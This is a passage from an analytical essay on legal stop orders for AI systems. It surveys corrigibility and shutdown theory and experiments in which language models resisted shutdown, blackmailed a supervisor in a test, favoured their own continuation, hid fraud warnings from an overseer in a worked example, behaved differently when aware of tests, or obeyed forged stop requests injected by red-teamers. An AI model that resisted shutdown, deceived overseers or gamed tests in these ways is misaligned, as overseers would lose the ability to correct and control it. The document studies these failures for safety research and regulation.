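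This approach puts the burden on the firm, which stays stopped until it proves that the danger is gone. An expiry date shifts the burden to the authority, which has to justify the stop again or let it lapse. A strict 90-day limit alone could have let the MAX return to service without a repair, but if a stop has conditions and no limit, an agency can keep a safe product off the market by delaying its tests.

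Perez combines the two. An emergency order would state its reasons, expire after a short period unless the authority showed again that it was necessary, and specify the conditions for restarting and who may certify that the firm has met them. Affected parties would get prompt review. A drafter could add a deadline for the authority, such as ten days to test a fix after the firm submits it.

The certifier's independence also matters. In the June case, CAISI tested the new safeguards, but CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had issued the directive. An outside evaluator would have less reason to defend the original order, though it would need access to the model and to the government's evidence.

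Some researchers would avoid the need for stop orders by using AI chips that stop working unless a manufacturer or regulator periodically renews their authorisation. A firm could then no longer keep a dangerous system running simply by judging it safe. But whoever controlled the renewals could stop a safe system by doing nothing, so the firm would need a right to a renewal decision by a fixed date.

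Private stops need restart rules too. An employer that suspends its recruitment software under Article 26(5) can decide the next day that the risk has passed and turn the software back on, because the article sets no condition for resuming use. A simple amendment would require a written record of what changed, who approved the restart and what test the software passed. The employer would still make the decision, but an inspector could later check it against the record.

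## Defining a system that does not resist being stopped

A stop order works only if the system stops when someone carries the order out. An agent that can send email and rent servers might first copy itself elsewhere, or persuade its operator that nothing is wrong. A non-resistance requirement would forbid an AI system from preventing its own stop or influencing the decision to stop it. Drafters must decide what counts as influence, and researchers have been proposing formal definitions since 2015.

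### Why a goal can be a reason to avoid a stop

Suppose a payment agent's only goal is to pay as many of the month's 100 invoices on time as it can. It has paid 40 when it finds an email in which the accountant asks a colleague for the password to the stop control. If she stops the agent, 60 invoices stay unpaid. The agent ranks plans by how many invoices they get paid, so a plan that includes deleting the email ranks higher than one that leaves it alone. The agent can act on that ranking without fearing death. The computer scientist Stuart Russell's version of this point is "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead," which is cited in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016).

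The argument applies to an agent that has information about the stop, can prevent it, and chooses actions by their effect on its goal. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, gives the example of MuZero, a DeepMind game-playing program that has no information about being shut down and no way to prevent it. An agent with access to a company's email may have both the information and the means.

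The third assumption is more doubtful. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) points out that an agent may have several goals, one of which could be respect for people's wishes. Staying on might help with the invoices but conflict with the agent's goals as a whole. So the argument gives a reason to expect some agents to resist, but does not show that any particular agent will. *ShutdownMod* (2026) reviews experiments in which some language models tampered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a task.

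### Corrigibility and the shutdown button

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call a system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction. At a minimum, a corrigible system:

1. tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off;
2. does not attempt to manipulate or deceive them;
3. tends to repair safety measures such as a shutdown button if they break, or at least reports the fault;
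4. preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates other systems.

They then tried to express the simplest case, a shutdown button, mathematically. Their agent assigns each outcome a number, called its utility, and takes the action with the highest average utility, weighted by probability. The function that assigns these utilities has to meet five requirements. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button, have no incentive to prevent the press, have no incentive to cause it, build other agents only if they also obey the button, and otherwise do its normal task.

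The second and third requirements are in tension. Suppose finishing the task is worth 10, there is a 50 percent chance that someone presses the button, and shutting down in response is worth *c*. Leaving the button alone is worth 5 + 0.5*c*. If blocking the button reduces the value of finishing the task by 1, blocking is worth 9, which is better whenever *c* is below 8. If the agent can get someone to press the button without losing any value, doing so is worth *c*, which is better whenever *c* is above 10. Only a *c* from 8 to 10 removes both incentives. If blocking loses just 0.1, the range shrinks to between 9.8 and 10. And if the agent later gets a task worth 30, a shutdown value of 9 gives it a strong incentive to block the button.

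Stuart Armstrong, one of Soares's co-authors, had proposed a repair called utility indifference. When someone presses the shutdown button, the agent receives as much utility as it would have expected to gain by continuing. Soares and colleagues proved that such an agent will give up no utility to change the probability of a press, but they also found two faults in the version they analysed.

The agent will also give up nothing to keep the button useful. If it writes the control software for a building site's heavy machinery, it won't accept any delay to make the machines obey a shutdown signal. This violates the requirement about other agents.

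The second fault is that the agent can have a reason to rig the button, because it plans as though nobody will ever press it. Suppose the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Just watching the toss is worth 5. But if the agent builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads. The agent counts only the outcomes in which the button is unpressed, so it values this plan at 10. A trading agent of this kind would have an incentive to arrange its own shutdown on every day it loses money.

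In their view, adding a penalty for deception does not solve the problem either. The agent would still gain from influencing its programmers, so it would have an incentive to search for methods that the penalty's definition of deception does not cover. They would rather build a system that never searches for such methods.

They also doubted that anyone could easily define "shut down". If an agent has started constructing a building, halting its cranes at once could endanger people nearby, but dismantling the half-finished structure would keep parts of the agent running for days. They found no solution, and a decade later *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) judged that there had been little progress on defining goals that are both useful and corrigible.

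### Safe interruptibility and what a learner learns

A system that learns from rewards can learn to avoid being interrupted even if nobody gave it a goal that favours this. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 1 for carrying in a box from outside and 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors. It rains half the time, and whenever the robot is out in the rain, a person shuts it down and carries it back in. Trips outside therefore earn only 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors.

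Their remedy is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's behaviour instead of as a feature of the world:

*actual behaviour = θI × interruption policy + (1 − θI) × learned policy*

The interruption policy is what the robot does during an interruption, such as standing still. *I* is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how strongly the situation calls for an interruption, and θ is a cap on the chance of interruption that rises towards 1 over time. A learning method is safely interruptible if, for every choice of *I* and interruption policy, there is a schedule for θ under which the learned policy approaches the policy that would be best if nobody ever interrupted again.

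Some common methods already meet this definition. Q-learning estimates an action's value by assuming that the best available action will follow, so forced actions do not distort the estimate. Sarsa does not meet the definition because it uses the action that actually followed, even if that action was forced. It would meet the definition with a small change, replacing the forced action with the one Sarsa would have chosen.

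The proofs for these two methods need several assumptions:

- The reward function is correct. If it wrongly rewards the robot for ramming shelves, a safely interruptible robot learns to ram shelves, however often someone stops it.
- The robot tries every action in every situation again and again. This is why the cap starts below 1, and it means that pressing the button sometimes has no effect. With a button that always worked, the robot might never find out what lies beyond the point of interruption. The Machinery Regulation requires the opposite, because nothing may prevent a machine from stopping after a stop command. A robot that has already learned the best policy can do without the cap.
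- The number of situations is finite, and the robot can get from any of them to any other. Orseau and Armstrong also construct an idealised agent that copes with far more complex worlds, but no computer could run it.

"Safely Interruptible Agents" leaves open whether policy-search methods, which adjust behaviour directly and include much of the reinforcement training of language models, can be made safely interruptible. Its definition also does not cover planned interruptions, such as a nightly shutdown, for which a system ought to prepare.

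### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues looked for a reason an agent would leave its off switch alone. In their game, a robot aims only to produce value for a human but is uncertain how much value a particular action has. The robot can act immediately without consulting the human, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

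Suppose the payment agent could pay a batch of invoices early to collect discounts. With probability 0.9 the invoices are genuine and the company gains €10,000. With probability 0.1 they are fraudulent and the company loses €20,000. In thousands of euros, the options are worth:

- acting at once: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7
- deferring to an accountant who never errs: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9
- switching itself off: 0

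Deferring is worth 2 more because the accountant blocks the fraudulent batches. Now suppose she makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whether the batch is good or bad:

*value of deferring = 0.9 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.1 × 20 × e = 9 − 11e*

This exceeds 7 only if *e* is below 2/11, about 18 percent. If *e* is higher, an agent that cares only about the company's money does better by bypassing her.

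The more accurate the agent is, the fewer mistakes the accountant can make before deferring becomes worse than acting at once. If the agent can rule out most frauds itself, so that only 1 percent of batches are bad, acting at once is worth 9.7 and deferring is worth 9.9 − 10.1*e*. Deferring is then better only if the accountant errs in less than about 2 percent of cases. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, in the limiting case, an agent that is certain of an action's value has no reason to defer to a person who might get it wrong. If the human never errs, deferring is always at least as good as the alternatives, and strictly better if the agent thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

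A constant error rate is a simplification. In the original game, people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The probability that the human allows an action worth *U* is 1/(1 + exp(−*U*/β)), where a larger β means more mistakes. If β is 5, the accountant wrongly blocks 12 percent of the good batches but lets through fewer than 2 percent of the bad ones, and deferring is worth about 7.9. If β is 10, those rates rise to 27 and 12 percent and deferring is worth 6.3, so the agent does better by acting at once.

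*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) later reached a similar conclusion, proving that when the human is not fully rational, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain. A designer could add uncertainty, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that more uncertainty than the evidence supports makes the robot less useful.

The incentive also depends on the robot having no source of information other than the human. If the payment agent could check the invoices with the suppliers, it might disable the switch, check them, and decide for itself.

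However, a system should not always defer. In the original example, a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. A legal rule could address this by specifying who may stop the car. The game has no such rule, and its robot defers only as long as the person's judgment adds value. The game is therefore a poor model for a law that gives an overseer the right to stop a system even when she is mistaken.

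### Shutdown instructability

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, give a definition that does not depend on how the system works inside. A system acts, a human either requests a shutdown or does not, and the system responds. *H* = 0 means that the human requests a shutdown, and *S* = 0 means that the system and anything it has created have shut down. *U* is the value of the outcome to the human, with zero as a neutral level. A system is shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

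- **Obedience:** P(*S* = 0 | do(*H* = 0)) = 1. If someone requests a shutdown, the system is certain to shut down. The "do" means that this must hold even for a request that the human would not normally have made.
- **Vigilance:** P(*C* = 0) = 1, where *C* = 0 means that the human is vigilant. A vigilant human requests a shutdown whenever, given what she has observed, continuing has a lower expected value than stopping.
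- **Caution:** E[*U* | do(*S* = 0)] ≥ 0. On average, a shutdown leaves the human no worse off than the neutral level.

Each condition rules out failures that the others allow. A system that was only obedient could ensure that nobody ever wanted to stop it. A hospital agent could be obedient and have vigilant overseers, yet become the only means of running the infusions, so that stopping it would always do more harm than letting it continue. The caution condition rules this out. Carey and Everitt prove that a system that meets all three conditions has a non-negative expected value for the human.

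Shutdown alignment is a weaker property than shutdown instructability: every shutdown-instructable system is also shutdown aligned, but the reverse is false. A shutdown-aligned system shuts down whenever a vigilant human would request it, whether or not anyone does. This is attractive where nobody can watch the system all the time, but it allows some odd behaviour. In one example, a chatbot manipulates its user into asking for the opposite of what she wants, then does the opposite of what she asks. It is shutdown aligned because it shuts down exactly when it should. But if she changed her mind and wanted it to obey, it would still do the opposite of each request, whereas a shutdown-instructable chatbot would do as she asked.

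Vigilance is the hardest condition to apply, because it depends on what is really good for the human. Carey and Everitt offer an algorithm that performs the task as well as the three conditions allow, but they concede that it needs the human's true utility function. A designer who knew that function could build a system to pursue it directly. Vigilance also depends on the particular overseer as well as the system, so the same software could pass with an alert accountant and fail with a tired one.

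A system that meets the definition in a test may not meet it elsewhere. *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) studies this problem using a simpler standard, under which a system must eventually reach a shutdown state but may resist for a while first. Suppose all nearly optimal ways of pursuing a goal lead to shutdown within an average of *N* steps. The paper proves that in a sufficiently similar setting, those at least twice as close to optimal lead to shutdown within an average of *N* + 1 steps. However similar the settings are, this guarantee can fail if the system can "play dead" by entering a state that closely resembles shutdown but that it can leave.

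### Thornley's three theorems

Thornley asks for an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Three theorems show why this is difficult. Here, an agent "prefers" one option to another if it reliably chooses the first, regardless of its internal workings.

The first theorem is that an agent that prefers the outcome in which the button stays unpressed will try to keep it from being pressed, and an agent with the opposite preference will try to get it pressed.

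Second, a useful agent will usually prefer either an earlier or a later shutdown. For example, suppose an agent looks for facts and prefers to find more of them. If it can find between zero and five facts in either a short run or a long one, there are 36 possible pairs of a short run and a long run. The agent can be neutral between the two runs in at most 6 of those pairs, so it prefers an earlier or a later shutdown in at least 30.

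Under the third theorem, the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up to prevent a shutdown. For example, an agent patient enough to prefer finding 101 facts tomorrow to finding 50 today will give up the 50 to prevent a shutdown and find the 101.

The proofs rest on nine assumptions about the agent. To be sure that an agent will leave the button alone, a designer has to know that it violates at least one of them.

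| Assumption | Theorems | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| A new option does not change its preference between two others | 1, 2, 3 | Utility indifference becomes possible, with the faults described above |
| Its preferences are transitive: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C | 1, 2, 3 | Thornley sees no way that this would protect the button |
| It looks at least one step ahead | 1 | The agent can hardly plan, so it is of little use |
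| It prefers a higher chance of the better outcome | 1 | It cannot act sensibly under uncertainty |
| It does not care how probability is divided between equally good outcomes | 1 | Again, no clear protection for the button |
| It does not care whether it has interfered with the button, only what results | 1 | It may leave the button alone out of aversion |
| It has complete preferences, so the slightest improvement breaks any tie | 2, 3 | It can stay neutral about when it shuts down |
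| It cares only about its results at each step and the time of shutdown | 3 | It could prefer one of two runs with the same results and the same shutdown time, and the proof fails |
| It accepts less now for enough more later | 3 | It pays less to interfere but is also less useful |

The obvious approach is to train an agent to be averse to interfering with its shutdown button. Thornley objects that nobody can tell how far the aversion extends. If engineers punish an agent for blocking the button until it stops doing so, it may have learned only not to block buttons, and could still hide its behaviour, make threats, or build a decoy button. The aversion might also be too weak to stop the agent from taking an opportunity larger than any it met in training.

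Thorstad thinks these results need further assumptions before they support fears of catastrophe, and distinguishes conditional from unconditional preferences. A dog that has picked up something disgusting would rather eat it, but drops it when its owner asks. An agent might likewise prefer to continue until someone asks it to stop. This explains obedience well but is less helpful for the period before the request, when an agent could learn to avoid being asked, as a dog can learn to eat where its owner isn't looking.

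*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) shows that no single reward function can satisfy all five of Soares and colleagues' requirements across every decision problem of a certain kind. In these problems, an agent maximises a single stream of rewards and gives later ones less weight. The agent earns nothing after shutting down, but it can instead rewire its reward signal to a constant more than twice the highest normal reward. The result does not cover agents that rank several objectives separately.

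### Proposals that give up an assumption

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes agents with incomplete preferences. POST stands for "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories", where a trajectory is one possible life of the agent, from start to shutdown. A payment agent with this property would prefer paying 40 invoices in an hour to paying 30 in an hour. It would choose at random between a one-hour run and a two-hour run, however many invoices it could pay in each. It would therefore not leave even one invoice unpaid to make a longer run more likely.

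People have gaps in their preferences too. Someone might choose at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet always choose mint with chips over plain mint. But if the mint were changed for the worse by enough, such as by adding raisins, they would choose pistachio. The agent, by contrast, has to stay neutral after every such change, however large.

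To train neutrality about run length, engineers give the agent less reward for repeatedly choosing runs of the same length, in an environment where it cannot observe or remember its earlier choices. Its best strategy is then to vary the length at random. Thornley and co-authors report that this works well in simple learning agents. It is unclear whether it would also work in a more capable agent with much more at stake, and Thornley raises a similar question about trained aversions. One argument that it would is that neutrality about length is a far simpler lesson than "do not interfere with the button", and simpler lessons are easier to instil.

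Another worry is that a trader could exploit the gaps in the agent's preferences through a series of exchanges that leaves the agent paying for something it could have had for nothing. The agent might then fill those gaps to protect itself. Thornley answers that the agent can avoid exploitation by making a plan at the start and sticking to it. This requires training the agent to keep to plans, and without that training its neutrality may not last.

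Thorstad objects that solutions to the shutdown problem carry a "high safety tax" in lost performance. Under Thornley's proposal, the agent acts as though it cannot affect when it will shut down, so it might do nothing about a disk that is filling up and about to crash it.

Benavoli and colleagues (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, would instead give shutdown commands lexical priority. The agent first compares its options by whether they obey the command and considers the task only to break ties, just as a dictionary orders words by their second letter only when the first is the same. An agent with an ordinary penalty of 1,000 for disobedience would disobey for a task worth 2,000, but an agent with lexical priority would obey however much the task was worth. They argue that an AI system must also represent uncertainty and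 allow for gaps in human preferences.

They assume that preferences about a shutdown instruction are simple enough for a person of limited rationality to understand. If people are confused about what they are asking for, an agent that gives their instruction strict priority will act on that confusion. Perez adds that the agent's surroundings must be able to handle the move to a safe state. An agent that stopped in the middle of an infusion would satisfy the priority but harm the patient. Another problem arises if the priority covers preserving the ability to obey as well as obeying. Soares and colleagues warned that an agent told to preserve its shutdown behaviour "at all costs" might spend its resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

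Vincent Conitzer's proposal for shutdown safety valves drops the requirement that an agent not want to be stopped. In Perez's account, the agent's primary goal is to be switched off, and useful work is secondary. A weak agent does the work because it cannot reach the switch. An agent strong enough to defeat its containment shuts itself down, like a valve that opens when the pressure gets too high.

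The scheme assumes that developers will stop building stronger AI once a valve has opened. If they patch the containment and continue, the valve has only given them a warning. Soares and colleagues' third requirement points to a second weakness. An agent that cannot press its own button may do harm to make someone else press it, and in this scheme, the weak agents are the ones that cannot reach the switch.

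### A system that obeys but edits what its overseer sees

Suppose the payment agent stops whenever the accountant tells it to. Before each batch, however, it gives her a summary from which it has removed every fraud warning. She sees nothing wrong and never tells it to stop. The definitions give different verdicts:

| Definition or proposal | Does the agent violate it? |
|---|---|
| Corrigibility | Yes, if removing the warnings is an attempt to deceive her |
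| Safe interruptibility | No. It concerns what the agent learns from interruptions, and there are none |
| Off-switch game | Yes, in substance. She has no real chance to object, so the agent has in effect acted at once |
| Shutdown instructability | Only if the batches lose money on average |
| Shutdown alignment | Only if the batches lose money on average |
| Thornley's three-part problem | Yes, if it removes the warnings to avoid a stop |
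| POST | Only if it gives something up to delay a stop. It may still hide warnings for other reasons, such as avoiding vetoes of single payments |
| Lexical priority | No. It disobeys no command |
| Shutdown safety valves | Yes, since the agent should want a stop. It has more reason to invent warnings than to hide them |

The agent passes all three conditions for shutdown instructability, which is surprising because Carey and Everitt write that a system meeting those conditions cannot use deception or withheld information to avoid shutdown. It passes because their test of vigilance depends on what the human has observed. The accountant sees the same clean summary every time, and the average batch behind it is worth 7. Given that information, continuing is better than stopping, so a vigilant accountant has no duty to stop the agent, even though an honest summary would have raised the value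 to 9.

If a fraudulent batch cost €100,000, the average in thousands of euros would be 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1. A vigilant accountant would then have to stop the agent even after a clean summary. This accountant trusts the summary and lets the agent continue, so the agent fails the definition. The definition therefore catches concealment only when it makes continuing lose money on average. Carey and Everitt accept a version of this consequence in their example of a system that cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power.

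Corrigibility gives the stricter answer, but it depends on what the agent was trying to do. An inspector would have to show that the agent removed the warnings to mislead the accountant rather than, say, to keep the summary short. Carey and Everitt chose a definition based on behaviour partly because it is easier to test. In this case a behavioural test could also avoid judging intent by comparing how often the accountant stops a batch when she sees only the agent's summaries, which is never, with the one batch in ten that a careful accountant would stop if she saw the full invoices.

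## Testing whether AI models accept being shut down

A regulator could check a non-resistance requirement by giving a model some work, telling it to stop, and counting how often it carries on. The regulator wouldn't need to settle what the model intends. Researchers have run several such experiments since 2025, with failure rates ranging from zero to 97 percent. For some models, one sentence in the instructions accounts for most of the difference.

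### Maths problems and a shutdown warning

Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish ran one of the largest tests of whether AI models accept being shut down, with more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Each model had to request and solve maths problems one at a time. Partway through, a message warned that the next request would trigger a shutdown. A run counted as resistance if the model still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 percent of runs, according to Thorstad.

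In those runs, nobody had told the models to allow the shutdown. When the user's message told them to, resistance fell to 0 percent for GPT-5 and 2 percent for o3, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67 percent when the message added that the shutdown mattered more than the current task. The rate fell to 2 percent only when the message gave the shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction".

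Models also resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, than when it was in the user's message. This is awkward for drafters, because a company would naturally put a permanent rule about stopping in the system prompt. Even when explicitly told not to interfere, models resisted up to 97 percent of the time.

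### Finishing the task or preserving itself

The models in this experiment had conflicting instructions, since a shutdown prevented them from finishing the problems. A team at Google DeepMind tested whether this conflict explained the resistance. Thorstad reports that resistance disappeared in three leading models once the team's instructions included how to comply. It also disappeared when the prompt included the information that a more capable system would replace them, although a strong drive to survive should have increased resistance. When the team moved the shutdown to the end of the task, the models complied every time.

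One of the original study's authors replied that the two teams mostly agree. The models resisted in order to finish the task, and the study had never claimed they wanted to survive. The author added that researchers can find a prompt that removes almost any behaviour, but that finding one does not explain why the behaviour occurred or predict when it will return.

The accountant whose payment agent ignores her suffers the same loss whatever the reason, but the reason affects the remedy. Clearer instructions can resolve a conflict between two orders, but they might do little against a drive to survive.

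Evidence that AI models have a drive to avoid being shut down is weak. In one test that Thorstad describes, Claude 4 learned from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) points out that harmful action was the only option in this study that preserved the model's goal. Models may therefore have treated the scenario as a puzzle with one solution.

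*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tests models without giving them an unfinished task. A model recommends whether to replace an AI system, once in the role of that system and once in the role of its potential replacement, with the same performance figures each time. If the model recommends keeping the old system in the first role but replacing it in the second, its advice depends on its role. This bias was strongest when the two systems' performance differed by less than 2 percent.

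A test on a single agent could miss some forms of resistance, because an agent might also protect other agents from being shut down. Fortune (2026) describes University of California research in which models acted to preserve one another.

### Ordinary work and newer models

Some shutdown tests have models solve maths problems and warn them that they will be shut down, which is an unusual kind of work. *The Shadow Self* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) instead tested 21 agents in realistic workplace scenarios that contained no harmful request. Agents took a risky action, such as deceiving someone or leaking data, in 15.8 percent of cases where the scenario gave them a motive to resist a shutdown or a restriction. In another 1.5 percent of these cases, they considered a risky action but didn't take it.

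An agent that leaked a file in such a scenario counts towards the 15.8 percent even if it would have obeyed a stop command, so the figure does not measure how often agents refuse to stop. The rate was higher, 26.0 percent, in scenarios that offered a tempting shortcut than in those that threatened shutdown.

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models computing tasks with an official procedure and a shortcut that was usually forbidden. Two of the seven tasks involved shutdown controls. In one, the agent had to finish its analyses before the computer it was using went out of service. Across all seven tasks, the models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1 percent, and two Gemini models accounted for about two-thirds of those runs. Blocking the official route raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points, while telling the models that success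 was critical had no comparable effect. This pattern also fits the view that models act mainly to finish the task.

*ShutdownMod*, co-written by Thornley, provides the most recent rates for stop commands. It inserted a stop request into recordings of agents at work and tracked how seven models responded. The recordings came from two programming benchmarks and a collection of real developers' conversations with coding agents. The main experiment used 50 recordings from each source, six wordings of the request and ten points of interruption, for a total of 63,000 tests across the seven models. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from the trusted operator.

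The researchers also ran smaller tests without the signature check. In some, they planted a stop request in a file or query result that the agent read while working. An agent should ignore a stop request found there. The results below are for Terminal-Bench 2, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands.

| Model | Ignored a genuine request, with signature check | Ignored a genuine request, without check | Stopped for a planted request, without check |
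|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

The check helped every model except DeepSeek V4 Pro. But in the developers' conversations, 61 percent of the failures came after the check had confirmed that the request was genuine.

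Without the check, 77 percent of failures on the two benchmarks were silent, meaning the model kept working without refusing or asking for a delay. An inspector who counted only refusals would miss most of these failures. The wording of the request also mattered. One request told the agent to stop because it had used 95 percent of its token budget, the amount of text it may process. Kimi K3 treated this as a reason to hurry and wrote that it needed to "quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

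OpenAI and Anthropic had both released newer models by September 2026, the month before these results appeared. Newer models are not necessarily better behaved. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. UK AISI was not testing shutdown, but its finding is a reason to repeat shutdown tests for each new model.

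### What 3,000 clean trials would prove

Suppose a law requires that a model ignore fewer than one stop command in a thousand. If the model ignores each command with probability *p*, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* trials is:

*chance of a clean record = (1 − p)ⁿ*

If a model obeys the stop command in all *n* trials, the 95 percent upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/*n*, the rate at which there would be a 5 percent chance of seeing no failures. A laboratory therefore needs about 3,000 clean trials to support a claim that the failure rate is less than one in a thousand. If one trial fails, it needs about 4,700 in total. Even at a failure rate of one in a thousand, a provider's agents would ignore an average of five commands a day if they received 5,000 stop commands daily.

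Four models in *ShutdownMod*, including Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, had no failures in the developers' conversations. Each gave 50 × 6 × 10 = 3,000 responses, but these came from only 50 conversations. If the responses were independent, 3,000 would be just enough to put an upper bound of 0.1 percent on the failure rate. If the conversation alone determined whether a model stopped, there would be only 50 independent trials, and the upper bound would be about 6 percent. The right figure is probably somewhere in between.

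*ShutdownMod* accounts for this by resampling whole tasks when it estimates uncertainty. Without the signature check, Fable 5's rate is 23.0 percent, with an interval from 17.3 to 29.3 percent. That is about as wide as 190 independent responses would give, although the test collected 300. This method doesn't work when a model never fails, because every resample also has no failures. It gives Grok 4.6 an interval of 0.0 to 0.0 percent for 300 responses on the other benchmark. Under the 3/*n* rule, the failure rate could still be as high as 1 percent, even if all 300 responses were independent.

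The trials also have to resemble the conditions in which people will use the model. The DeepMind team had 1,000 clean runs with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the resulting upper bound of 0.3 percent applies only to that wording in that set-up. When the team tried Schlatter and colleagues' clarified instructions in the same set-up, the models complied less often. Similarly, a company that used Fable 5 without a signature check could not rely on the model's clean record with one. *ShutdownMod* tested only software work, so its results may not apply to an agent that pays invoices or adjusts infusions.

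### When a model recognises the test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would at work. Suppose it always stops when it recognises a test, and recognises a share *a* of them. Only the other trials are informative, so the upper bound becomes:

*upper bound = 3 / (n × (1 − a))*

If a model completes 3,000 trials without a failure but recognises 41 percent of them as tests, its failure rate in ordinary use could be as high as 0.17 percent. If it recognises 95 percent, the upper bound rises to 2 percent, and if it recognises them all, the trials set no upper bound on failures in ordinary use. The formula also assumes that the unrecognised trials are otherwise typical of ordinary use.

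The 41 percent comes from a real test of a different kind, in which the evaluator Apollo Research found signs of test awareness in 41.1 percent of samples from GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort, according to Forkast. In a system card, the report that a developer publishes with a model, Anthropic says that Sonnet 5 mentioned significantly more often than earlier models that it might be in a test. Researchers cannot rely on counts of such remarks, because Anthropic also found that Mythos 5 did not always put its awareness into words. Nobody therefore knows the true value of *a*.

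More realistic tests should help. *ShutdownMod* used two other AI models to estimate the probability that each transcript came from a test. Their estimates averaged at least 0.95 on the two benchmarks and 0.79 for the developers' conversations. For those conversations, the average was only 0.43 before the stop request appeared, so the request itself was a strong clue. However, the two models also gave transcripts of real work from a separate collection an average of 0.81, and their estimates are only a rough guide to what the tested model recognises.

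Chen and colleagues told GPT-4.1 either that its actions had real consequences or that the scenario was fictional. It took a risky action in 85 of 400 scenarios when told the consequences were real, and in 75 when told the scenario was fictional. The direction of the difference is worrying, but the evidence is weak because chance could explain a gap of ten scenarios.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low" for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, citing uncertainty after incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. A regulator should likewise consider incidents as well as planned shutdown tests.

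### Agents that stop for anyone

A model could pass all these tests by stopping whenever anyone asks. An attacker could then halt a company's payroll by putting a stop request in an invoice.

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) had twenty researchers spend two weeks trying to make AI agents misbehave. The agents had email accounts, a chat service and control of their own computers. In one case, a researcher adopted the display name of an agent's owner. The agent noticed the deception in a channel where it already knew the researcher, but in a new private channel it accepted the researcher as its owner. It began preparing a system shutdown on the researcher's orders and deleted the files that held its memory and settings.

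In another case, a researcher used a genuine privacy complaint to press the same agent for larger and larger concessions. The agent agreed to leave the server and stopped responding to other users until its owner said it could stay. The agent had also adopted a set of rules that an outsider could edit. When the outsider added a rule telling it to get other agents to shut down, it tried to do so. These individual cases don't establish a failure rate, but they show that systems need to check who sent a stop command.

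The planted requests in *ShutdownMod* show the same weakness across several models. Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely ignored a genuine request, but it stopped for 26 of the 32 planted ones. Qwen 3.8 27B stopped for none of the planted requests but ignored almost half of the genuine ones. A requirement that scored only obedience to genuine requests would favour Gemini 3.1 Pro, and one that scored only resistance to planted ones would favour Qwen 3.8 27B. The law should therefore set a limit for each kind of error. The test should also include more than 32 planted requests, since even Qwen's perfect score on them is compatible with a true failure rate of about 9 percent.

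A signature check lets an agent distinguish genuine shutdown requests from forged ones, if the operator keeps the signing key secure. *ShutdownMod* warns that agents might still accept subtler forgeries than the ones it used.

### A stop that does not need the model's cooperation

A failed test is more informative than a passed one. If a model ignores a tenth of genuine stop commands in a test, a regulator has good reason to keep it out of work where stopping it matters, regardless of why it ignored them. A pass is better evidence than the provider's word, but only for the model, instructions and kinds of work tested.

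A pass also shows that a model meets only part of a non-resistance requirement. *ShutdownMod* measures what happens once a shutdown request arrives, so an agent that manipulated its operator into never making one would get a perfect score. The payment agent that removes fraud warnings from its summaries could pass this way. A pass does not show that anything has stopped, because the test records the model's decision to terminate without checking that a running program has ended.

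The company therefore needs a second way to stop the agent, such as revoking its access to the bank or ending its program from outside. Perez considers failure normal in complex systems like these, and so proposes safeguards for when a stop fails.

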